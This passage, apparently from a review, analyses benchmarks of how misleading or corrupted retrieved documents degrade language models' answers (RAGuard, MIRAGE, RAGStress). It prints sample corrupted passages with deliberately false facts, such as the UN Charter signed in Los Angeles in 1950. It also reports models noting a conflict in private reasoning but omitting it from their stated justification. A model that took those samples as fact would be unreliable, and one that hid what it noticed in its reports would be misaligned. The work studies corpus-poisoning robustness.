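True passages with the wrong scope harmed models' answers, but much less than false passages did. Showing models the correct passage as well almost removed this harm, since a figure for 2016 and a figure for 2015 can both be right. A false passage contradicts the correct one, and its effect depended on their order. Models chose the wrong option 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

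Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a true passage applied to the question. On a subset of 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatched passages, even though each passage stated its scope. Even for the mismatches they recognised, the models picked the wrong option 20.3% of the time when answering with the passage in view. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors caused by true passages, mainly by making the models decline to answer. They also gave fewer correct answers with this instruction, even when the right passage was present.

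Compared with these figures, the drop in RAGuard looks too large to come from accurate but misdated posts alone. The comparison is rough because the questions, models and answer formats all differ. In particular, models tested on RAGuard cannot abstain when a post seems unreliable.

### How much of the drop was built in

A sceptic can object that RAGuard's main result is circular. Zeng and colleagues chose the misleading posts because each had led a language model to the wrong verdict, then showed that such posts mislead language models. A large drop in accuracy is partly a result of that choice, just as exam questions that one good student got wrong will look hard to other good students.

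The objection is right that Claude's fall to 36.0% does not estimate how often Reddit posts mislead it, because the test leaves out every post that led GPT-4 to the right verdict. The labels give a better idea. About one in nine posts led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and the share was 40% among posts from which it could draw any verdict.

However, the wording of the labelling prompt weakens this criticism. GPT-4 had to judge the claim from the post, so a wrong verdict may only mean that GPT-4 correctly reported which side the post took. In the main test, the models had to find the true verdict and received a warning about the posts. A model with good background knowledge could recognise that a post argues against a true claim and reject the argument. Most of the tested models often failed to do this, and the labelling did not guarantee that they would.

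Zeng and colleagues offer two replies. In one, they had other models label posts and measured the agreement with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. That correction matters because two labellers assigning labels at random in RAGuard's proportions would agree on about 56% of posts. The agreement they found makes it unlikely that the labels reflect a quirk of GPT-4. It doesn't answer the sceptic's main point, because models with similar training could agree because they share a weakness.

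The other reply is that GPT-4o, which is closely related to the labelling model, lost less accuracy than other models did. If the posts were misleading because of something peculiar to OpenAI's models, GPT-4o should have lost the most. This is decent evidence against a narrow kind of circularity. But GPT-4o may just be better at resisting bad evidence, and the posts still had to mislead some model to enter the test.

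Lopsided labels may be a more serious problem. In the first 100 claims on the card from UCSC-IRKM, 85 posts are labeled misleading, and 81 of those belong to true claims, so GPT-4's usual mistake was to reject a true claim. The counts below leave out the irrelevant posts.

| PolitiFact's verdict | Posts on which GPT-4 accepted the claim | Posts on which GPT-4 rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | 42 (supporting) | 81 (misleading) |
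| False | 4 (misleading) | 54 (supporting) |

GPT-4 rejected the claim on 135 of these 181 posts, or 75%, although only 58 of the posts belonged to false claims. The hundred claims are the first in alphabetical order rather than a random sample, and 67 of them are true, compared with half of the whole dataset. That difference is much too small to explain the imbalance.

If the pattern holds across the dataset, the misleading-only test consists mostly of true claims. A model that answers "false" whenever the evidence looks weak would score close to zero without being misled by the posts. The warning in the prompt could encourage this by making a cautious model reject the claim along with the post. So a score below 50% might mean that the posts misled the model, that it tends to answer "false", or both. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims would show which, and a test set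 with equal numbers of each would remove most of the ambiguity.

Only 788 of the dataset's 2,648 claims have a misleading post. A fair measure of the harm from these posts needs the no-retrieval baseline for those 788 claims alone, since they may be easier or harder than the rest. Of the first 100 claims, 38 have at least one misleading post, and 34 of those 38 are true. A model that leans towards "false" would do worse on such claims than on the full set, even without seeing the posts.

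The label also doesn't specify how a post misleads. Zeng and colleagues describe misleading posts as selective, incomplete or biased, but GPT-4 sorted them by the verdict they suggested, so a lie would get the same label as an omission. The 1,812 posts probably include invented statistics, honest mistakes, outdated figures, jokes and sincere opinions, in unknown proportions. RAGuard therefore shows that real posts can mislead models, but it can't show that true statements with misleading framing do. To show that, someone would have to check each sentence in a sample of the posts and also look for missing context, which omission detectors try to find.

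### Newer models on the same posts

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026), which tests whether the same document helps some models and harms others. Zhou gave 13 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 212 claims from RAGuard. Each claim had at least two supporting posts, one misleading post and one irrelevant post. For each claim, the models answered once with no evidence and then once with each of four posts on its own. Zhou did not warn the models that a post might mislead.

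A single post changed whether the answer was right in 16.8% of cases for the least affected model and 51.5% for the most affected. These figures include wrong answers that became right, and half of the posts were supporting ones, so they don't measure how often posts misled the models. They do show that individual Reddit posts still affect newer models' answers. Zhou switched off step-by-step reasoning in all but one of the models, which may have made those models easier to sway.

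Irrelevant posts also changed the models' results. Zhou compared the models in pairs and counted the cases in which the same post changed the result for both. Misleading posts did this 2,240 times and irrelevant posts 1,179 times, although each claim came with one post of each kind. A post that gave GPT-4 no basis for a judgment in 2025 could evidently still sway other models in either direction.

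Zhou also tested whether each pair's pattern of agreement about which posts helped and which harmed held across two halves of the claims. For misleading posts in RAGuard, the correlation between the halves was 0.71. It was only 0.10 on RAMDocs, a dataset of open-ended questions with planted misinformation. When Zhou turned the RAMDocs questions into a choice between two answers, the correlation for misleading documents rose to 0.59, though this result uses only part of the data. A true-or-false format may therefore make models' reactions to misleading evidence look more consistent than they would be in free-form answers.

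## Four kinds of corruption made from true passages: the MIRAGE test

RAGuard's posts mislead in unknown ways because nobody controlled how people wrote them. For *MIRAGE*, a paper from July 2026, Eletter and colleagues instead collected ordinary web passages and had a language model rewrite each one to introduce one of four faults: a single-fact error, a contradiction, misleading framing or a fabrication. The paper mainly presents a defence that compares passages with one another, but the researchers also tested five models without it. All five did much worse with the rewritten passages than with no passages.

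### From web page to corrupted passage

The test has 766 questions from four existing datasets, and each question needs an answer several sentences long. LongFact supplies 250 open-ended questions about things, events and concepts, such as what the model can say about the Palace of Versailles. AlpacaFact supplies 233 requests for facts, Biography supplies 183 requests for a person's life story, and FAVA supplies 100 requests for information.

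These datasets contain questions but no documents, so the researchers searched Google for each question and saved the title, excerpt and web address of the top results. A retriever ranked the saved results by similarity to the question and kept 20 of them. These passages are "clean" in the sense that nobody had rewritten them, but they may still contain errors from the original web pages.

The rewriting model received the question, one passage and the name of the family to produce. Its prompt defined the families as follows:

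- **Unambiguous:** change one prominent, checkable fact and leave most of the passage alone. This is a single-fact error.
- **Conflicting:** openly contradict a key fact in the original, for example by swapping dates, names or causes.
- **Misleading:** keep some truths, but select, omit or frame details so that the reader reaches a wrong conclusion.
- **Fabricated:** invent plausible details that don't exist, such as a committee, a study or some figures.

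In every family, the new passage also had to stay on topic and sound like a neutral encyclopedia, with no jokes, citations or web addresses and no hint that anything was wrong. The model returned it with a family label and a short note for the researchers on what was false.

The researchers also limited the size of the edits. A rewritten passage was meant to keep between 50% and 80% of its tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the amount of change was separately capped at 0.75. It isn't clear how these limits fit together, since changing three-quarters of a passage's tokens would leave only a quarter, but they may count changes differently. The 80% limit was evidently not strict, because a printed example about the United Nations Charter keeps 39 of its 43 words, or 91%.

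These passages fall between the one-name swaps of Longpre and colleagues and the fully written passages of Xie and colleagues. Most of the real text remains, but the rewriting model can adjust the words around a false fact, which an automatic swap can't do.

The rewriting model produced 15,320 passages, 20 for each question. They divide almost evenly into 3,891 unambiguous, 3,862 fabricated, 3,793 misleading and 3,774 conflicting passages. Mixed retrieval uses ten of a question's rewritten passages, and fully corrupted retrieval uses all 20.

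Even when every retrieved passage has been corrupted, many of the facts in them are still true. Each passage keeps much of its original text and has its own errors, so one passage about the UN Charter might give the wrong year and the right city, and the next might do the reverse. A model that compared the passages carefully could recover some of the correct facts.

### Scoring an answer that makes many claims

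A long answer can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about their career, so the researchers could not mark the whole answer right or wrong. They used VeriScore, an automatic measure that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). A language model lists the answer's checkable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction, and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. The system then searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges whether the results support it.

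An answer's score, called F1@K, combines precision and recall. If the answer makes C claims and the search results support S of them, its precision is P = S/C. Its recall is R = S/K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in answers to that dataset. F1@K is 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim has support.

Suppose K is 20. An answer with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, which gives a score of 0.67. An answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. Precision alone would rank the second answer higher. *TriQua* (2026) describes this as a limitation of older measures, which let a model raise its score by writing less.

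K is a crude standard, because a question about an obscure person may not have 20 facts worth telling. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops the recall figure for this reason and reports the number of supported claims instead. This matters less when comparing MIRAGE's conditions, because they use the same questions. Researchers still use VeriScore, which is the main test of factual accuracy in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example.

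The model that checks the claims is not given the passages used to write the answer. Suppose a corrupted passage gives 1950 as the year countries signed the UN Charter, and the answer repeats it. A checker using the same passage would mark the claim as correct, so the test would reward the model for repeating the error. A separate web search should return 1945. The MIRAGE researchers also told the checker to reject claims with small errors in dates, numbers or names, which are errors their rewriting often introduces.

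The clean passages came from Google too, so if a model copies a mistake from a web page, the checker may find the same page and accept the claim. This could account for a little of the benefit of clean retrieval, but it wouldn't explain why corrupted passages lower the score.

VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer is full of falsehoods. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from models' answers against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 3%. The rest were inconclusive, often because a claim was too vague or no result mentioned part of it. VeriScore also gives cautious answers low scores, and an answer that only says the sources disagree would get zero. Some of the fall in MIRAGE's scores may therefore reflect sensible caution, but the averages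 don't show how much.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. Two people who checked 150 of MIRAGE's scored claims agreed on 87% of them. Four other language models judged 600 claims and agreed with VeriScore 92% of the time on average. Errors at that rate could obscure a difference of a few points between two models, but they are unlikely to produce the differences between conditions.

### Lower scores than with no passages

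The table gives the average VeriScore over the four datasets for three of the undefended models, as a percentage.

| Model | No passages | Clean | Half corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 41.7 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's score fell 45 points when every clean passage was replaced with a corrupted one. Losing good evidence explains only about nine of those points, since the model scored 75.9 with no evidence at all. The other 36 came from seeing the corrupted passages. Compared with its score without evidence, Llama-3.1-8B gained only two points from clean passages and lost 44 from corrupted ones. A system using that model could therefore lose far more from bad retrieval than it would gain from good retrieval.

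GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two OpenAI models, was no more resistant than GPT-4o-mini. Both lost 45 points between clean and fully corrupted retrieval. These are small models, well behind the best ones of late 2026, so we can't tell from these results how a leading model would do.

The other two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, averaged 32.7 and 30.9 with every passage corrupted. The Mistral average may be too high, because it includes a score of 47.6 on FAVA that another table in the paper lists as 27.6. The lower score is more plausible, because the higher one would mean Mistral did better with all the passages corrupted than with half of them.

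Corrupting the first half of the passages caused most of the loss. GPT-4o-mini lost 31 points when ten of its 20 passages were corrupted and another 14 when the rest were, and the other two models in the table show the same pattern. But in *Magic Mushroom*, scores fell most steeply when the last sound document was gone. The difference is probably due to the kind of answer required. A model can give a short answer from one good source and ignore the rest, but a long answer draws dates, places and names from many passages, so each corrupted passage can add a mistake even when a correct version is nearby.

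Scores also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On Biography, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 from memory, 84.5 with clean passages and 22.7 with corrupted ones. On AlpacaFact, the corresponding scores were 76.4, 79.6 and 52.9. The model knew less about the people in Biography, so clean passages helped it more and it was less able to check the corrupted ones.

These scores can't be turned into flip rates, because VeriScore gives each answer a grade between 0 and 1 instead of marking it right or wrong. A fall from 85.3 to 39.9 could mean that nearly every answer's score dropped by about half, or that about half of the answers fell to near zero.

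Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, found a similar fall on 110 questions from the same pool, with five text passages each. A language model graded whole answers instead of separate claims. GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.77 from memory, 0.92 with clean text and 0.43 with corrupted text, even though its prompt told it to express uncertainty when the evidence was unreliable or conflicting. The two studies share a lead author and much of their method, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

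In one example from that study, the corrupted text described the Palace of Versailles as a modestly decorated military headquarters in Lyon. GPT-4o-mini, which also received an image with a false caption, answered that the palace was built as a fortress, serves as a military headquarters and stands in Lyon. Without this evidence, it had described the palace as a royal residence near Paris.

### Do the passages match their labels?

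The case for MIRAGE's design depends on whether its four families really contain four kinds of corruption. The paper prints one example of each.

| Label | Original passage | Rewritten passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague. | It sits in Geneva. |
| Conflicting | Delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in June 1945, and it took effect that October. | They signed it in Los Angeles in June 1950, and it took effect that October. |
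| Misleading | The hacker Kevin Mitnick died in 2023. He had spent five years in prison for fraud and illegally intercepting communications. | He died in 2022. He had served three years for theft and trespassing. |
| Fabricated | Two yachts race for the America's Cup, a trophy nicknamed the Auld Mug. | Three yachts race for it. Its nickname is the Silver Cup, and it dates from 1820. |

The first example fits its label. The passage moves the court to another city and country and leaves everything else alone.

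The UN Charter passage is conflicting only in a weak sense. It gives two other years and another city, which amounts to three single-fact errors, but it never denies that delegates met in San Francisco or that the charter took effect in 1945. The prompt allows this because it lists swapped dates among its examples of contradiction. By that standard, though, any single-fact error also contradicts the original, and the two families differ mainly in how many facts the model changes.

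The Mitnick passage is the clearest mismatch. It changes the year of his death, the length of his sentence and the crimes he was convicted of, and anyone with a reliable biography could refute all three. The only trace of framing is the phrase "minor offenses", where the original refers to various computer and communications crimes, and even that is closer to a false description than to a selective one.

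A misleading version could leave out the words "convicted hacker" and end the account with his arrest in 1995. Every remaining statement would be true, but a reader might conclude that no court ever convicted him.

The America's Cup passage mixes addition with swaps. Its date of 1820 is an added detail, as a fabrication should be, but the third yacht and the new nickname replace facts in the original. The passage also contains no invented study, committee or rule, so it is easier to disprove than the imaginary Halvorsen Committee was. A reader can look up how many yachts take part.

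Four examples can't show how common such mismatches are among the 15,320 passages, but the prompt makes them likely. Its general instructions require every passage to be factually wrong and to change "at least one concrete, verifiable atomic fact", so a model that misleads by framing alone breaks them. The Mitnick passage is what one would expect from a model trying to follow both these general instructions and the instruction to mislead by framing.

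The rule also affects fabrications. Adding a sentence about a nonexistent committee changes none of the facts already in the passage, so the model may also swap a fact to satisfy the rule. Under these instructions, a changed fact is common to all four families, which differ in what else the passage contains. The families are even harder to tell apart because the prompt calls for "at least one" strategy, so a passage could combine two and still carry a single label.

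This makes the corrupted passages easier to catch. A perfect NLI classifier would miss two of the four relvadine passages, but it would flag all four of MIRAGE's printed examples, because each contradicts something in its original. A defence may therefore handle MIRAGE's "misleading" passages well without being able to detect misleading framing.

*Trust Before Fusion* uses the same four families and gives a better example of misleading text. In the original passage, only some of the patients in a trial had milder symptoms on a drug, and the results didn't show that it worked for patients in general. The altered version leaves out both limits and suggests that the drug helps most people. However, Eletter and colleagues describe this as an illustration of the type, not a full generated passage. Their generation prompt required at least two changed facts in every passage, so no passage could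 contain just one factual error or mislead through framing alone.

That study also shows why a label from the rewriting model is weak evidence. A program assigned a family to each of 550 passages before the model wrote them, and the model returned the matching label every time, but it was only repeating the family it had been asked to produce. It could return "Misleading" with a passage full of wrong dates, and the check would not catch the mismatch.

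People would have to read a sample. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) did this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* for MontageLie, a dataset in which a language model retold the plots of books and television episodes with the events in a misleading order. Annotators read 200 of the altered texts and recorded whether the meaning had changed, whether the events were intact and whether the text read smoothly. At each level of difficulty, at least 94% passed each check. The second check matters most for misleading framing, and the Mitnick passage would fail it. MIRAGE's human checks covered the NLI labels used in its defence and the VeriScore labels, but not the four families.

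### Why the scores can't rank the four kinds

The paper reports scores by model, dataset and share of corrupted passages, but not by family. Its results show that a roughly even mixture of the four families does serious harm, but not how much each family contributes. Either single-fact errors or fabrications, for example, could account for most of it.

The existing answers would not be enough to work this out. In fully corrupted retrieval, the model writes one answer to each question from 20 passages that come from a mixture of families. A false claim in that answer could not always be traced to a single passage, because several might have contributed. A cleaner test would run each question four more times, with passages from only one family each time.

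Even then, the score might miss the effect of well-made misleading passages, because VeriScore checks claims one at a time, and an answer made up of true claims can still leave a false impression. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of such methods, because readers infer more than the stated claims support. If a model repeated the shortened account of Mitnick's arrest, every claim would pass, and the answer would lose points only if it made too few claims.

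Zheng and colleagues measured this weakness in FactScore, an earlier measure that also splits a text into small claims. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FactScore using GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5 at telling accurate summaries from reordered ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2 when it judged each summary as a whole. They did not test VeriScore, but it also verifies each claim separately and probably has the same weakness.

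MIRAGE is also harder to compare with RAGuard because the two use "conflicting" differently. In MIRAGE, the word names one of the four families and covers a quarter of the corrupted passages. Zeng and colleagues use it more broadly, so all of MIRAGE's corrupted passages would count as conflicting under their definition.

Comparing separate scores would also require passages with similar numbers of errors. In the printed examples, the unambiguous passage changes the location of one institution, the conflicting passage changes two years and a city, and the misleading passage changes a date, a prison term and the crimes. If models did worse on misleading passages, it might be because those passages contain more errors.

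## Kind of error against severity of error: RAGStress

Unlike MIRAGE, *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested each kind of corruption separately. It gave five models the same 700 exam questions with four kinds of damaged document, each at three levels of severity. For four of the five models, documents that gave only a wrong answer did the most harm. Documents that gave both the right answer and a wrong one did less harm to those four, and typing errors and filler did little harm to any model.

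### Thirteen versions of each document

The questions come from MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Yang and colleagues turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article. Each article contains the question, the correct answer with its letter, and the four options with an asterisk beside the right one. It ends with a statement that it draws on authoritative references. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article.

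Suppose a question asks how many bones an adult has, and the options are A) 186, B) 206, C) 226 and D) 246. The clean article states that the correct answer is B) 206. The table shows how each kind of damage would change this invented example.

| Kind of damage | What the article now contains | What the severity level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | "The correct answer is C) 226." | How easily a reader could confuse the wrong option with the right one |
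| Contradiction | "The correct answer is B) 206", then a sentence saying that C) 226 is correct | How confident the added sentence sounds |
| Numeric typo | "The correct answer is B) 2006." | How large the slip is |
| Filler | The correct answer, then two or three sentences about something else | How far those sentences stray from the subject |

Silent replacement, which the paper calls factual corruption, produces a single-fact error. The contradictions are conflicts inside one passage, like the self-contradictory documents that Gokul and colleagues built. Filler, or "relevance poisoning", adds nothing false about the question. The test includes no misleading framing and no category of invented studies or committees. Its severity levels measure something different for each kind of error, so a "moderate" typo is not comparable to a "moderate" contradiction.

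In each condition, the system searched only the documents with one kind and one level of damage and gave the model the five closest matches. The collection holds one such document per question, so normally four of the five were about other questions. The prompt did not warn the models that a document might be wrong.

### Accuracy by kind of damage

The table gives accuracy as a percentage, averaged over the three levels of severity for the damaged documents.

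| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Silent replacement | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

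Because every model scored close to 100% with clean documents, the flip rate is almost the same as the drop in accuracy. Silent replacement flipped about 25% of Opus's correct answers and 70% of Qwen's, while contradiction flipped about 11% and 58%. The range of 25% to 72% that Yang and colleagues give for the two kinds together can describe only silent replacement, because Opus's 11% for contradiction falls outside it.

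Silent replacement left all five models below their no-retrieval baselines. Llama scored 27.2%, which is close to chance for four options. A model that copied the wrong letter every time would score zero, so Llama must have rejected the document on about a quarter of the questions, unless some of the replacements failed. For example, if Haiku changed the sentence but left the asterisk beside the right option, the document would still point to the correct answer. The quality check that the paper describes covered only the documents' format.

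Filler cost at most 4.6 points on average. The one larger drop was Llama's, to 89.1%, when the filler was furthest from the subject.

The typo results are weak evidence about how models handle wrong numbers in general. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can read "B) 2006", answer B and get full marks, but someone who asked the same question without answer options would get a false number. In *ClashEval*, where models had to give the number itself, GPT-4o accepted most altered values. Many MMLU answers contain no number, and Yang and colleagues don't explain what Haiku did with those. If only a quarter of the answers had a number to change, Qwen's 7.5-point drop overall would be a 30-point drop on those questions.

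### Why the contradictions did less harm

Opus, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen scored 12 to 15 points higher with contradictory documents than with silently altered ones, and Llama scored 4.5 points higher. Sonnet 4 scored 1.2 points lower, entirely because of the moderate contradictions. It scored higher with subtle and obvious contradictions than with silently altered documents.

The likely reason is that a contradictory document still contains the right answer. A model that doesn't know how many bones there are and reads only "226" can't arrive at 206. If it reads both numbers, it can guess between them, and a vague memory may be enough for it to pick the right one.

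Opus's results are good evidence for this explanation. It scored 78.6% with no documents and 89.2% with contradictory ones, so these documents helped it overall even though each contained a false statement. If Opus chose correctly on every question it could answer without documents, and picked at random between the document's two answers on the rest, it would score 78.6 + 21.4/2 = 89.3%. The close match may be a coincidence, but it shows that Opus didn't need special skill at spotting errors to get this score.

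The other four models fell far short of that standard. The same strategy would have given Qwen about 92%, but it scored 42.1%. Qwen and Llama did worse than if they had picked at random between the right answer and the added one, both of which were in the text, so they probably favoured the added statement. That would be understandable, because a sentence that contradicts an earlier one often reads like a correction.

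The paper describes the contradictions in two ways, and the explanation depends on which is correct. The main text defines a contradiction as a document that asserts a wrong answer against the model's own knowledge, which would make it hard to distinguish from silent replacement. The appendix defines it as a statement added to a document that keeps its original answer. Opus's gain over its no-retrieval baseline fits the appendix much better. The descriptions of filler also differ, since it replaces the document's content in the main text but follows that content in the appendix. The appendix must be correct about filler, because Llama could hardly have reached 94% if the filler had removed the answers.

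Experiments with separate documents also suggest that having the right answer available helps. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) collected 920 pairs of web pages on yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. In each pair, one page supports the correct answer and the other the wrong one. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) ran the same test on six small open models. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

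| Pages shown | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Correct page | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Wrong page | 64.5 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 94.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Wrong page, then correct page | 81.1 | 78.8 | 71.4 |

Adding the correct page recovered most of the loss, although a whole page contains arguments as well as an answer. All six open models did better when the correct page came first, and reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of their answers. RAGStress always puts the correct statement first, which may have made its contradictions less harmful than if the false statement had come first. Nobody has tested a version with that order.

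### Knowing the answer is weak protection

Models that knew more were not always harder to mislead. Qwen answered 83.1% of the questions correctly without documents, compared with 78.6% for Opus, but scored 45 points lower than Opus after silent replacement. Sonnet 4 had the best score without documents and still lost nearly half of its correct answers.

Knowledge matters somewhat, since Llama was the weakest model both with silent replacement and without documents. Five models are too few to measure a correlation. But on the health questions too, a high score with no page did not guarantee a high score with the wrong page. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o with no page, but 22 points worse with only the wrong page. Among the six models that Han and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest score with no page and the second-lowest with the wrong page.

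The comparison between Opus and Qwen may be less reliable than it looks. The RAGStress program scored each response by the first letter from A to D that it found. If it did so literally, a response that began "Based on" would count as B, whatever the model went on to answer. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, nine months after Sonnet 4, yet scored eight points lower without documents, and a formatting problem like this could be why. If Opus's true accuracy without documents was higher than the measured 78.6%, its resistance to false documents would be less surprising and its apparent gain from contradictory documents would be smaller. The health tests don't have this problem, at least for the open models, because Han and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

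### The dip at moderate severity

Severity made almost no difference to silent replacement. Each model's scores at the three levels were within three points of one another, whether the wrong option was easy to confuse with the right one or clearly worse. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that plausibility had a large effect on GPT-5.2. The difference may arise because exam writers choose wrong options to tempt students, so even the worst option in an MMLU question is more believable than a claim about a dance party on Phobos. The models may also have copied the stated letter without weighing the answer.

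Contradictions gave a different pattern. The table shows accuracy as a percentage at each level.

| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 35.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 23.1 | 33.9 |

Four of the five models did worst with moderate contradictions, and Opus hardly changed. The paper bases its claim that the kind of corruption matters more than its severity on a comparison of subtle and obvious versions, which misses the drop at moderate severity. Sonnet 4 scored nearly 15 points lower with moderate contradictions than with subtle ones, a far larger gap than the one between its averages for contradiction and silent replacement.

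Yang and colleagues warn that some of the dips may be due to chance. That seems too cautious, because for all four models the 95% confidence interval for the moderate level lies entirely below the intervals for the other two levels. But something other than severity could have caused the dips. All four models read the same documents, so their results are not independent. If Haiku's "moderate" documents differed from the others in some unintended way, every model could show a dip.

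The prompt told Haiku to hedge subtle contradictions with qualifiers and to make obvious ones bold and unqualified. Hedged claims may be too weak to sway a model and bold ones too crude, which would make moderate claims the most persuasive. Alternatively, Haiku's moderate contradictions may have named the wrong option more clearly, or been worded as corrections more often. People never checked the severity labels, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. One test would be to have people rate a sample of the documents without seeing the labels, then check whether the dip follows their ratings.

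Studies that grade plausibility instead of tone have found a more consistent trend. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn news articles into false claims at three levels: open falsehoods, mixtures of true context and invented detail, and subtle distortions. Other copies of the model then wrote evidence for each claim and revised it until it looked credible. The researchers asked models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

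Without the invented evidence, GPT-5's average belief ratings were 1.19 for open falsehoods, 1.70 for mixtures and 1.94 for subtle distortions. With it, they rose to 2.86, 3.65 and 3.91. In both cases, the subtler the claims, the higher the ratings. But the evidence added about two points to both mixtures and subtle distortions, so most of the difference between those two levels was already present without it.

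*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were asked to carry out tasks, such as updating a hospital's trauma guidelines, using false documents. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out the false claim fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Language models supplied the plausibility scores here too, so this study has the same weakness as RAGStress.

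None of these results directly contradicts the dip. In RAGStress, a subtle contradiction is one stated hesitantly, and its claim may be no closer to the truth. Several experiments support the finding that accuracy falls as falsehoods become more believable, but only one batch of documents supports the idea that moderately confident contradictions are the most dangerous.

### When clean documents remain in the pool

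Yang and colleagues also let the retriever search the whole collection, which contains 12 damaged documents for each clean one. About 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged, yet accuracy fell much less than with silent replacement alone.

| Model | No documents | Whole collection | Silent replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 95.0 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 91.3 | 50.4 |
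| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 81.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 74.7 | 27.2 |

Three of the five models did better with this mostly damaged collection than with no documents. But in MIRAGE, corrupting half of the passages was enough to make GPT-4o-mini do worse than it did without retrieval.

This is partly because much of the text counted as damaged in RAGStress is harmless. Of the 13 versions of each document, seven give only the right letter: the clean one, the three with typos and the three with filler. Three more give both the right letter and a wrong one, and the other three give only a wrong one. If the retriever picked evenly among the versions, more than half of what it returned would support only the right letter. A collection in which 79% of documents gave a wrong answer with no sign of error would probably do far more harm.

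Yang and colleagues conclude that mixed and worst-case tests can reverse the ranking of systems. Only Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 switch places between the two columns, and they were less than two points apart with silent replacement. The mixed test can also hide large differences, which is a more useful result. Sonnet 4 and Qwen were almost level when the retriever searched the whole collection, but Sonnet 4 was 22 points ahead when every document contained a silent replacement.

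### An answer key with some entries changed

Each document in RAGStress repeats the exam question and gives the letter of an answer, so the near-perfect scores with clean documents suggest that the models copied the letter. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording, questions with no correct option and wrong official answers. At that rate, about 45 of the 700 questions in RAGStress would be faulty. Qwen matched the official answer on all 700, so it probably repeated some wrong official answers.

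Copying is a reasonable response to a document that claims to give the correct answer to the exact question. A model might be more careful with an ordinary web page, where it has to find the relevant claim and judge the argument for it. The scores are therefore better for comparing kinds of damage than for predicting how often a model will fail in practice. Even those comparisons depend on one generator, Haiku, which wrote all the damaged documents. Two of the five models belong to the same Claude family, which could have made Haiku's writing more persuasive to them or easier for them to recognize as false.

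Longer documents can mislead stronger models too. For part of their study, Luo and colleagues used encyclopedia-style articles that argued for a wrong option in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They kept only questions that all five models could reliably answer without help. One question describes a young man with a stab wound whose heart is under pressure from fluid around it, and the false article recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. On these questions, the models followed the article more often than not. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

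Multiple-choice scoring also doesn't show whether a model detected the problem. Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each answer. Across their own questions and two older datasets, only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families often identified the conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of the justification. RAGStress records only a letter, so a model that repeats a false answer with a warning gets the same mark as one that repeats it without comment.

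## Invented medical rules and exceptions: MedMisBench

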